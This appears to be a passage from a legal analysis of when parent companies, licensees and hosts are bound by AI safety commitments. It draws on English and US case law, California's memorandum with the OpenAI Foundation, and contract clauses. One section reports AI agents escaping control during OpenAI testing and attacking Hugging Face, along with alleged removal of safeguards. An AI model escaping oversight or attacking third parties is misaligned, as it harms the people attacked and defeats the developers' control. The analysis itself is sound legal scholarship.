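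Direct liability would make Parent responsible for its own decision, but would not bind it to Lab's promise. People injured by the unfiltered model could claim that Parent's committee was careless. A customer claiming breach of Lab's contract would still have to sue Lab, unless it had some other ground for including Parent.

### Taking on a duty of care

English courts can hold a parent company liable for negligence, the law on carelessness that causes harm, and they have paid particular attention to what parents publish. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers claimed that discharges from a copper mine had poisoned the water they drank and used for their crops and livestock. A Zambian company, Konkola Copper Mines, owned the mine. Konkola's British parent, Vedanta, had 19 employees, eight of them directors, in a group of 82,000. The villagers sued both companies in England,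 partly because the subsidiary might not have been able to pay.

The UK Supreme Court had to decide only whether the case could go ahead in England, which depended on whether the claim against Vedanta was arguable. The judges rejected the defendants' argument that it would be a new and controversial extension of the law for a parent to owe a duty of care to its subsidiary's neighbours. In their view, the relationship between parent and subsidiary was neither special nor conclusive, and the ordinary rules already covered cases where one person has a duty to protect others from someone else's harmful activities. Cambridge University Press' *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (2019) notes that the judges declined to sort corporate groups into fixed categories because groups can be managed in so many ways.

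The villagers drew much of their case from Vedanta's own publications. A report called *Embedding Sustainability* said that the parent's board oversaw its subsidiaries, and the judges took it as a sign that Vedanta had assumed responsibility for environmental standards at the mine. The report described a set of rules and also claimed that Vedanta trained staff in them, monitored compliance and enforced them.

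White & Case's *Supreme Court finds UK-domiciled parent company may owe duty of care* identifies three ways a parent's policies can help to establish a duty of care. The parent may issue group-wide guidelines that the subsidiary carries out, so an error in them can do harm wherever they apply. It may take active steps to see that subsidiaries follow its policies. Or it may tell the public that it supervises its subsidiaries, even if it does not. The law firm says the last two applied to Vedanta on the facts before the court.

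Two years later the same court applied this reasoning to oil spills in the Niger Delta. About 42,500 residents had sued Royal Dutch Shell, then the parent of the group, and its Nigerian subsidiary. The subsidiary operated the pipelines for a joint venture in which it held 30% and Nigeria's state oil company held 55%, so the operator was not the majority owner. The lower courts had found no arguable case against the parent. *Okpabi and others v Royal Dutch Shell plc and another* (UK Supreme Court, 2021) reversed that result, partly because internal documents not yet disclosed might show how far the parent was involved.

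The Supreme Court also corrected the Court of Appeal's emphasis on control. All parents can control their subsidiaries to some degree, and Quadrant Chambers' *Supreme Court revisits corporate responsibility* quotes the judges as calling control "just a starting point". Whether a parent owes a duty depends on how far it used its position to take over, intervene in, supervise or advise on the management of the activity that caused the harm. A subsidiary can keep the formal power to decide while the parent does much of the managing in practice. Gordon-Weeks and Muhlfeitova, in *Case Comment*, explain that Shell organised its group by lines of business, not by company, and that this was relevant to whether the parent had arguably taken on a duty.

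Neither decision established that a parent was liable. Vedanta settled on confidential terms in January 2021, before trial and without admitting liability, according to Slaughter and May. Solicitors Journal's *Alame v Shell* reports that the Shell case is due for trial in 2027. Shell no longer owns the subsidiary, now called Renaissance Africa Energy Company, and says that the residents are suing Shell as the former parent.

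In November 2025, the English High Court held a parent company liable for a disaster abroad, the 2015 collapse of a dam in Brazil. Sidley's *English High Court Finds BHP Liable* (2025) calls it the first such finding against a parent based in the UK and puts the value of the claim at about £36 billion. The judge applied Brazilian law, so the ruling is of little use for interpreting the English duty of care. BHP and another mining group, Vale, jointly owned the company that ran the dam. Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* explains that Brazilian courts consider factors such as control, financing, participation and economic benefit when deciding who counts as a polluter. Mishcon de Reya notes that a separate claim against BHP as a controlling shareholder failed. Under a law like Brazil's environmental statute, an investor that funds and profits from a dangerous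 AI model might be liable with much less involvement than *Bestfoods* requires.

A published AI safety framework is much like Vedanta's report. Suppose Parent publishes a framework for "all our models", says its board oversees safety across the group, and trains Lab's staff to follow the rules. Under English law, people M later injured could use those statements as evidence that Parent had taken on a duty to protect them. They might have a case even if Parent never did the training, because Parent told the public that it supervised Lab.

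However, a duty of care covers less than a promise. It requires only reasonable care, so Parent could depart from a detail of its framework without breaching the duty, and a negligence claim normally requires actual harm. It may also be hard to say who Parent owes the duty to. In *Okpabi*, one appeal judge worried about liability to an indeterminate class of people. His dissenting colleague replied that the residents near the pipelines were a limited and defined group. That reply would not work for a pathogen made with M's help, which could infect people anywhere.

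If supervising a subsidiary can create a duty, a parent can reduce its legal risk by supervising less. Bradshaw warns that companies may stop publicly describing their group-wide safety systems, or stop running them. Without those descriptions, claimants may struggle to show the arguable case they need before they can demand internal documents. *Domination of a Subsidiary* raised a similar concern about veil piercing, suggesting that some business people would be startled to learn that a parent could be penalised for close attention to a subsidiary. Reduced supervision could be especially harmful in AI if the parent has better security staff than the lab it owns.

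The objection has some force, but a parent that supervises well has met its duty of care. A parent that withdraws would also have to give up the good publicity, because it may still be liable for what it tells the public if it stops supervising but keeps advertising its oversight. Bradshaw's own answer is to remove the choice by legally requiring robust management systems and having a well-resourced public agency enforce the requirement. California's SB 53 partly does this for AI. If Lab is a large developer under that Act, it cannot lawfully abandon its framework to avoid being sued, although Parent may still be able to withdraw from Lab's safety work.

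In the hands-off version, Parent would probably owe no duty under *Vedanta* unless it had publicly claimed to oversee Lab's safety. In the hands-on version, it is at least arguable that Parent owed a duty even if it published nothing, because its committee shared in managing the releases. The injured people would still have to show that Parent's duty extended to them and that a careful committee would have refused the administrator account.

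### Common enterprise

Under American consumer-protection law, when the FTC sues over a deceptive practice, a court can find that the companies behind it formed a common enterprise and hold each of them liable for what any of them did. The FTC does not have to pierce the corporate veil. The rule is meant to keep companies that deceived the public as a single business from avoiding liability by dividing that business among several legal entities.

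In *FTC v. E.M.A. Nationwide* (2014), a federal appeals court said that judges generally consider whether the companies operate under common control, mix their funds, and share officers, employees, offices, advertising and marketing. No single factor decides the matter. Another appeals court, in *FTC v. Network Services Depot* (2010), looked for strongly interdependent economic interests or pooled assets and revenues.

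For safety commitments, this doctrine may be more useful than the others because it applies to statements. If Lab deceptively told consumers that M would always have a filter, a common enterprise finding would make Parent liable too, even if the model had injured nobody. The FTC would still have to prove the deception and show that the companies were sufficiently intertwined.

In the hands-off version, Parent's power to appoint directors would not be enough to make it answer for Lab. Almost every parent and subsidiary are under common control, so if that were enough, separate legal personality would mean little in FTC cases. The release committee in the hands-on version strengthens the case, but a court would also consider money, staff and marketing. If Parent sold M under its own brand, collected the revenue and supplied most of Lab's employees, the FTC would have a good argument. If the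 two companies kept separate accounts and dealt with each other on commercial terms, the argument would be much weaker, even though Parent approved every release.

Most cases applying the common enterprise doctrine have involved small companies that had the same owners and ran a scam together. A judge might hesitate to apply it to a large group with proper accounts and a real board in each company. Without common control or shared operations, a court would also more likely treat an AI developer and a cloud company that has invested in it as two businesses with a close commercial relationship. They could still seem to meet the test of interdependent interests, since each may depend heavily on the other for revenue or computing.

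### California's attempt to write an exception for AI

The California legislature tried to give courts a specific exception for AI groups in SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the June version of the clause, before further amendments. Under that version, liable defendants would have been jointly and severally liable, so a claimant could have recovered the whole amount from any of them. Courts would also have had to disregard corporate formalities in specific circumstances.

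The committee lists two such circumstances. In one, affiliated companies had designed their corporate structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability". In the other, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or an order to do or stop doing something. It is unclear from the committee's summary whether a court would need to find one or both. If frustrated recovery were enough, a group could lose its protection simply because the subsidiary that trained the model could not pay. Requiring a deliberate and unreasonable design as well would make the clause closer to ordinary veil piercing.

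Even on the narrower reading, the clause would have changed the law in the claimant's favour, because a court would not have needed to find that the parent dominated the subsidiary or committed anything like fraud. The clause also covered affiliated entities, a term that usually includes companies with the same parent, so a court might have imposed liability on a sister company that held the group's money. But the clause applied only to liability under the bill, so it would not have made a parent answer for its subsidiary's voluntary pledge.

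This clause concerned the group's structure and the recovery of penalties, so Parent's release committee would hardly have mattered. Even a hands-off Parent could have been liable if it had put M in a company with almost no assets to avoid paying for a catastrophe. But Parent could have been closely involved in Lab's decisions and still kept its protection, at least under the clause, if Lab had enough money to pay and could carry out a court's orders. SB 53, which California enacted the following year, has no equivalent clause, so courts there still have to use the general exceptions.

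## OpenAI: a nonprofit, the company it controls and the suits that name both

In November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and its subsidiary, OpenAI Group PBC, together over AI safety. The subsidiary is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. An ordinary parent company can lower its legal risk by supervising its subsidiary less. The Foundation has less freedom to do this because it told the governments of California and Delaware that it would oversee the PBC's work on safety.

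### The entities and what each controls

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit called OpenAI, Inc., now the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into the PBC, which has several limited liability companies below it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), in a suit about ChatGPT, describes a separate role for each of these companies. Florida has yet to prove these descriptions, but OpenAI (2025) also treated its companies as distinct when it listed one of them, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, as a separate party in its litigation with Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder. The table lists the activities of the PBC and the companies below it as Florida alleges them.

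| Entity | What it owns | What it runs | What it can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Shares in the PBC, including its Class N stock | Charitable grants and the Safety and Security Committee | Changes to the PBC's mission, sales of its material assets, and model releases |
| OpenAI Group PBC | The companies below it | Building, marketing and distributing ChatGPT | Its subsidiaries' decisions, as their parent |
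| OpenAI Holdings, OpenAI Global and OpenAI OpCo | Holdings owns the core intellectual property, and Global owns OpCo | OpCo develops ChatGPT commercially and manages subscriptions | Nothing the PBC or the Foundation decides |
| Microsoft | 27% of the PBC in October 2025 | Azure, which sells computing to OpenAI | No power to appoint the PBC's directors |

The Foundation controls the PBC through its Class N stock, whatever the size of its financial stake. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By September 2026 Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion, less than a quarter of investors' March valuation of the whole company. The Class N stock gives the Foundation's board the "sole" power to appoint the PBC's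 directors. The agreement with California does not call the board's power to remove directors "sole", so other shareholders may also be able to remove one.

Microsoft's stake, which Virginia Business reported as 27% at the time of the restructuring, has probably changed. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and another $15 billion in the autumn, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC for the later round. Microsoft is also a licensee and a supplier. Under the October 2025 deal, Fortune (2025) reported, it keeps rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, whichever comes first. Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft can't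 appoint the PBC's directors, so any say it has over releases, such as through the companies' joint safety board, has to come mainly from contracts.

### What OpenAI undertook to the two states

The California Attorney General's memorandum binds the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and not, at least directly, the PBC. It defines "OpenAI" as the Foundation together with its subsidiaries, but its terms apply only to the "Parties", which are the Foundation and the Attorney General. The signature fits this reading, because Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, signed "on behalf of OpenAI, Inc.", the Foundation's legal name. Under agency law, this committed the Foundation, and did not commit OpCo merely because it employed Hwang.

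Many of the clauses nevertheless describe what the PBC will do. It will publish the OpenAI Charter, which states the principles it uses to pursue its mission, and report publicly on its progress at least once a year. A majority of its directors will be independent. Because the Foundation gave the undertaking, it is the bound party even if the PBC is the one that fails to publish a report. This is the reverse of Parent and Lab, where the subsidiary made the promise. The PBC's own obligations come from its certificate of incorporation and its contracts with the Foundation, both of which the memorandum requires.

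The certificate must require the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues. They may not consider the shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". If another month of testing would cost the PBC $100 million in sales, the directors could not count that loss as a reason to skip the tests. The rule restricts their reasons more than their decisions, though, so they could still justify skipping the tests by arguing that a delay would hurt the mission, for instance by letting a less careful rival take the lead.

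The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees how OpenAI and its controlled affiliates handle safety when developing and deploying models. It can require safeguards and can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. The Foundation and the PBC must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, and send the state a copy. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. He may attend all PBC board and committee meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors, along with any further information they receive about safety.

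Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. This leaves some doubt about tests on unreleased models. The power to halt releases does not prevent accidents during testing before release. The committee's power to require "mitigation measures" is broad enough to cover a more secure test environment, but it is unclear whether the PBC needs the committee's approval before running a dangerous test.

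The Foundation must approve any sale of the PBC in writing and give California at least 21 days' notice before approving it. It must give the same notice before agreeing to change the PBC's mission, weaken its own Class N rights or move either headquarters out of the state. The Attorney General may hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. The notice clause does not give the state a veto, so the Attorney General would have to use other powers, such as those over charitable assets, to stop a sale.

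The Foundation controls OpenAI only as long as it holds the Class N stock, and its own board decides whether to give that stock up. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. If the Foundation gave up the stock, it could therefore still be bound by undertakings about a company it no longer controlled, and a buyer would not be a party to the memorandum. The Economic Security Project published a coalition's request that Attorney General Rob Bonta revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, possibly in 2027.

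The Delaware Department of Justice lists largely the same commitments, but its announcement attributes them to "the company" without naming the entity that made them. Delaware's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, so a member of the public probably could not enforce the commitments alone. California's memorandum requires disputes to go to the San Francisco Superior Court and sets no penalty for a breach, so the most likely remedy is a court order to comply.

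### Two accounts of nonprofit control

OpenAI has long defended its nonprofit's role. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that they had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Better evidence of the nonprofit's role came in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had delayed others by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is evidence of how the committee works in practice, but it is not a ruling on what the Foundation or the PBC owes to anyone.

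Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of labour differently at the same trial. He said the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe its powers. But the nonprofit has a committee that can halt the release of a model, which it would not need if it only made grants.

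Critics think the nonprofit's control is mostly formal. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, written before the restructuring, that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, although the nonprofit formally held a controlling interest. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, mainly because of the rule on how directors decide about safety, but still "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission.

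By September 2026 the group's main worry was whether the Foundation could use its powers. It found no public sign of staff assigned to oversee the PBC, and the Foundation had no chief executive. The committee consists of part-time board members. Every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, and OpenAI had not yet named the second nonprofit-only director it had promised by late October. The group acknowledges that much of this evidence is a lack of disclosure by OpenAI, so the Foundation may have more support than outsiders can see.

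The critics also have a stake in the dispute. Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote the September assessment, is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in a November 2026 suit against OpenAI and other developers, and Public Citizen is one of those plaintiffs. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Foundation has real powers and has used some of them, at least if Kolter's testimony is right. It is still unclear whether a few part-time directors know enough about the PBC's daily work to use those powers in time.

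OpenAI's safety frameworks add to the uncertainty about who promised what. Its Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and as of September 2026 still did not reflect the existence of two entities. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for AI. Not For Private Gain considers it much weaker than the Preparedness Framework. The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, for example, while the new one is largely limited to models it deploys to others. If SB 53's penalties apply only to the new framework, as the group's comparison implies, a lawsuit over a promise that appears only in the old one is more likely to allege that the promise was misleading.

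### The suits that name both entities

About 700 software agents running on experimental OpenAI models took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation, the PBC and 100 defendants the state has not yet identified, and refers to them collectively as "OpenAI". The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but removed safeguards during testing, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and did not comply with its own internal policies. The state also claims OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its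 agents more than 80 times during tests.

The complaint's introduction attributes all these assurances and failures to "OpenAI". A reader cannot tell from it whether the Foundation made the assurances, ran the tests or did neither. Each entity's role could affect how much it has to pay, because the state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. California will presumably have to connect each defendant to the violations it proves. Because the complaint includes unnamed defendants, the state could add a company such as OpenAI OpCo if the evidence shows that it ran the tests.

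California's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breach of the memorandum the Foundation had signed with the same Attorney General about a year earlier. The memorandum does not determine the parties' rights in other litigation, so the Foundation cannot use the state's approval of the restructuring as a defence. The state could still use the memorandum as evidence of what the Foundation had the power to do.

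Four days before California sued, four nonprofits brought a similar case against five AI groups. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also names the Foundation and the PBC and defines them together as "OpenAI". The nonprofits had to choose which legal entities to name for the other brands too. They named Google LLC, not Alphabet, for Google, and two companies, SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, for the former xAI.

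Florida's complaint of June 2026 is more specific about the Foundation. It concerns ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, such as encouraging suicide, and predates the attack on Hugging Face. Florida alleges that the Foundation sets the group's safety mission and its subsidiaries' policies, and publishes the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. It alleges that the PBC builds, markets and distributes ChatGPT. Florida separates these roles to show that its courts have jurisdiction over each defendant. It also alleges that the defendants "collectively" own, operate, control and market ChatGPT, so it has not committed to proving a separate wrong by each one.

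Florida links some defendants to safety promises and decisions more strongly than others. It names OpenAI Holdings because the company allegedly owns the technology and profits from it, which does not show that the company made a promise or decided anything about safety. Florida alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment. If Florida proves this, it would not need to pierce the corporate veil to reach him, because the claim concerns his own conduct.

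OpenAI disputes California's account. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California replies that the attack was foreseeable because people at OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. Pusateri's reported statement defends OpenAI as a whole and does not address whether the Foundation belongs in the case.

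These are all still allegations, and no court had ruled on California's claims by 17 November 2026, the day after the state filed them. At least eight states have sued over ChatGPT's effects on users, and OpenAI has responded that it built protections for children and will keep improving the model.

### What would make the Foundation answer for the PBC's promise

If California proves that the PBC promised secure testing and did not provide it, the most direct way to hold the Foundation to that promise would be to show that the Foundation made it too. The shared name would help the state. So would the date of the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI published it in April 2025, when the nonprofit existed but the PBC did not. The Foundation could answer that the for-profit arm wrote and applied the framework, and that the PBC has continued that arm's business. Records of who drafted and approved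 the text would be better evidence than the name on it. Florida will need similar records to show that the Foundation publishes the Model Spec.

If only the PBC made the promise, California could try to show that the Foundation directed the conduct that broke it, but ordinary oversight would not be enough under *Bestfoods*. The presumption that shared directors act for the subsidiary would not cover Kolter, who has no seat on the PBC's board, or the committee, which belongs to the Foundation. The committee was acting for the Foundation when it asked for two models to be delayed. The delays were not wrongful, but they suggest that the Foundation takes part in individual release decisions. California would need comparable evidence about testing, such as the committee's approval of the test environment or of the decision to remove safeguards.

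The state might also argue that the Foundation and the PBC are effectively one business, as the FTC does when it alleges a common enterprise. The state could point to the overlapping boards, the shared name and the PBC's duty to provide staff and resources to the Foundation for free. The Foundation would reply that the contracts between them and the committee's separate authority exist to keep the two separate.

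The Foundation is harder to hold liable for a power it had but did not use, because the law does not usually hold people responsible for failing to use a power unless they had a duty to use it. The memorandum authorizes the committee to require safeguards, but nothing specifies when it must do so. The Foundation's directors must still act with care and in support of the mission, and they might breach that duty if they made no serious attempt to oversee testing. The Attorney General, who supervises charities, could pursue such a breach, but Hugging Face probably could not. Hugging Face might have a better argument under the English approach in *Vedanta*, because the Foundation has undertaken to supervise the PBC's safety work.

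Much would depend on what the committee knew in the weeks before the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI fixed it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. If the committee approved the restart, California could argue that the Foundation directed the testing. If the committee knew of the danger and did nothing, the argument would be that it failed to use its power. If nobody told the committee, the Foundation would have a good defence to the claim that it directed the tests, but would have to explain to the two attorneys general how its oversight had missed them.

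## Contracts that pass a commitment to a host, customer or licensee

A contract binds only the parties who agree to it, a rule lawyers call privity. If Lab's licence requires Platform to keep M's filter on, the licence binds Platform but not Host, even though Host runs the model. A public promise binds only the party that makes it, so Lab's promise about the filter bound only Lab. Even if Platform knew about that promise when it took its licence, it was free to turn the filter off unless its own contract, its public statements or a statute required otherwise.

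American and English courts recognise a narrow exception under which a company that knowingly causes another to break a contract can be liable to the other party. If Lab had promised a hospital in a contract that M would always have a filter, and Platform knew this when it switched the filter off, the hospital might have a claim against Platform. The exception would not apply to a promise that appears only in Lab's safety framework, because it requires a contract.

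### A flow-down clause for M

A flow-down clause is a contract term that requires the other party to observe an obligation and, often, to pass it on to its own customers and suppliers. Construction companies and government agencies use such clauses to make distant subcontractors follow the same rules as the main contractor. Lab could have put this one in Platform's licence:

> (1) Platform shall keep Lab's latest biological weapons filter running whenever M is available to any user.
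>
> (2) Platform shall not let anyone else run M or change its safety settings until that person has agreed with Lab in writing to obey this clause.
>
> (3) Platform shall send Lab a daily record of the filter's status and report any interruption within 24 hours.
>
> (4) While the filter is off, Lab may suspend the licence and have M shut down.
>
> (5) This clause does not reduce Lab's own safety commitments.

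In the example, Platform would have breached paragraph (1) as soon as it switched off the filter. The biologists' complaints would be no excuse, because the clause makes no exception for legitimate research. Under paragraph (2), if Platform gave its administrator account to a reseller who had signed up to the clause, and the reseller turned off the filter, the reseller would be in breach. If the reseller had not signed, Platform would be in breach for handing over the account.

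A customer who tricked the filter into allowing a dangerous request would not breach the clause, since the filter would still be running. The clause also would not bind Host, which is not a party to Platform's licence. Paragraph (4) therefore works only if Lab's separate contract with Host requires Host to stop M when Lab asks.

Lab could sue Platform for breaking the clause, and a court might order Platform to turn the filter back on. Damages would be harder to get because Lab would have to prove its own loss, and the filter protects the public more than Lab's income. The licence could instead fix in advance the sum Platform owes for a breach, which courts will usually enforce if it is not excessive, or require Platform to cover claims that other people bring against Lab.

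The clause would also bind Platform without releasing Lab, and paragraph (5) only records that rule. Someone who owes a duty under a contract can usually have another person perform it, but remains responsible unless the party owed the duty agrees to release them. A customer with a contract could agree to release Lab. Nobody can do so on behalf of the whole public, although Lab could openly withdraw its promise for the future.

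If Lab promised that M would never be available without the filter, Platform's decision to turn it off would breach both Platform's licence and Lab's public promise. If Lab promised only to take reasonable steps, the licence clause requiring the filter would be good evidence that it had done so. That evidence would be much weaker if Platform's daily records showed that the filter was off and Lab never read them.

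### Usage policies, audits and joint approval

A usage policy is a list of prohibited uses that customers accept in return for access to a model. Like a flow-down clause, it passes obligations on to the customer, but in standard terms that few customers can negotiate. When a cloud company sells the model, the customer may accept the policy in a contract with the developer, the cloud company or both, and normally only a company that has such a contract with the customer can enforce it. Closing an account is quicker than suing, so a usage policy is most useful to a company that can monitor what its customers do and end their access.

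Audit rights help with the first of these powers and suspension rights with the second. Lab might reserve the right to inspect Platform's logs or test M without warning. But reserving a right to inspect does not create a duty to use it. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), workers at Walmart's foreign suppliers claimed that Walmart had failed to monitor the suppliers adequately. Walmart's supply contracts included a code of conduct on working conditions and allowed it to inspect factories, but a federal appeals court held that the company had only reserved a right to inspect and had not promised the suppliers or the workers that it would do so.

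By the same reasoning, people injured by M could not rely on an audit clause alone to show that Lab should have discovered the missing filter. They would have a better argument if Lab had told the public that it checked its licensees every month.

Two companies can also agree that neither will release a model until a joint board has approved it. If Platform then released a new version of M without approval, it would breach its agreement with Lab. An outsider would have little basis for complaint unless one of the companies had publicly said that the board approved every release. Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint safety board, but its members' approval could bind either company only to the extent that the contracts between them make it binding.

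### Parent guarantees

A customer that doubts whether Lab will keep its commitment, or could pay damages for breaking it, can ask Parent for a guarantee. Parent then promises the customer that Lab will perform, that Parent will pay if Lab does not, or both. The guarantee binds Parent by its own agreement, so the customer does not have to pierce the corporate veil or show that Parent ran Lab's business. Similarly, if Platform is a subsidiary with few assets, Lab can ask Platform's owner for a guarantee.

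Parent's obligations depend on the guarantee's wording. A guarantee limited to unpaid bills would not cover a missing filter, and one limited to damages would not oblige Parent to restore the filter. English law requires a guarantee to be in writing, as American states generally do. A guarantor is often released if the other parties materially change the guaranteed obligation without its consent. If Lab and the customer agreed to replace the filter with a weaker one, for example, Parent might no longer be bound unless the guarantee allowed such changes.

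Usually, only the person who received a guarantee can enforce it, so Parent's guarantee to one hospital would give other users of M no rights. The guarantee would cover all of Lab's safety framework only if the hospital's contract made the framework part of what Lab owed the hospital.

### When an outsider can sue

People who are not parties to a contract can sometimes sue on it as third-party beneficiaries. American courts ask whether the parties meant to give the outsider an enforceable benefit or whether the outsider would merely happen to gain. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court allowed such a suit only if the outsider would in fact benefit, a motivating purpose of the parties was to provide that benefit, and the suit would fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. An employee had sued her employer's payroll company, claiming that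 it had miscalculated her wages. She lost on this point because the employer had hired the company for its own convenience, even though accurate wages also benefited its staff.

People who fall ill because of M would meet the first of these requirements, since a biological weapons filter benefits anyone who might otherwise be infected. They could also argue that the filter's only purpose is to protect the public. Platform would reply that Lab wanted the clause to protect its own reputation, and that neither company expected to face a claim from everyone a pathogen might reach. Platform would probably win on the last requirement.

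In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term purports to benefit that person, unless the parties did not intend that person to enforce it. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. Companies often exclude these rights in a single sentence, and American contracts commonly contain a similar one.

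Developers could use the same freedom to let an outsider enforce the contract. Lab and Platform could give a named independent safety organisation the right to demand the logs and ask a court to restore the filter, without giving every member of the public a claim for damages. This would be useful if Lab were reluctant to sue an important customer. But the companies may leave such a term out because it would expose them both to a lawsuit they could not settle between themselves.

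### Claude Gov, run by others

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has produced a detailed account of what a developer can do once other organisations run its model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department has used Claude Gov, a set of versions of Anthropic's Claude model for national security users, since March 2025. It accesses them through other companies' platforms. The table compares their safeguards with those on the commercial version.

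| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic trains the model but cannot alter it once deployed |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Software records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Users agree not to use Claude for specified purposes | Fewer restrictions, but a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

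Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it provides Claude Gov to the department or to a main defence contractor. Cloud companies and the department test each new model before the department uses it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts or shut the model down. To change how Claude Gov behaves, it has to train a replacement, which must go through the same tests.

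The judge called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic decides how to train the model and whether to supply another, but it cannot tell whether anyone is obeying the policy. If the department used Claude Gov to monitor millions of Americans, Anthropic might learn of it only from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

It is also unclear whom Anthropic could sue. The companies whose platforms the department uses agreed to the policy. If the department accepted the restrictions only in its contracts with those companies, Anthropic would normally have to complain to the platform company, which would have to complain to the department. Anthropic also had a direct agreement with the department from July 2025, worth up to $200 million over two years, and could itself enforce any restrictions in that agreement. Americans under surveillance probably could not enforce the policy, because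 courts generally presume that the public cannot sue on government contracts. They would have to rely on the Constitution and surveillance law.

A commercial developer can end up in much the same position when a licensee runs the model on its own servers. Suppose Platform moved M from Host's data centres to its own. Lab could no longer ask Host to stop the computers, and would need Platform's cooperation to exercise its right to have M shut down. A well-drafted licence would require Lab's consent before such a move, or at least preserve Lab's access to the logs and require Platform to delete its copies of M when the licence ends.

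### A customer that refuses the terms

In the autumn of 2025, during talks about whether to make Claude available on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, the department told Anthropic that it would no longer accept usage restrictions. It wanted a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

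Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company also thought a promise to obey the law would not be enough to limit surveillance, because AI made possible forms of it that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

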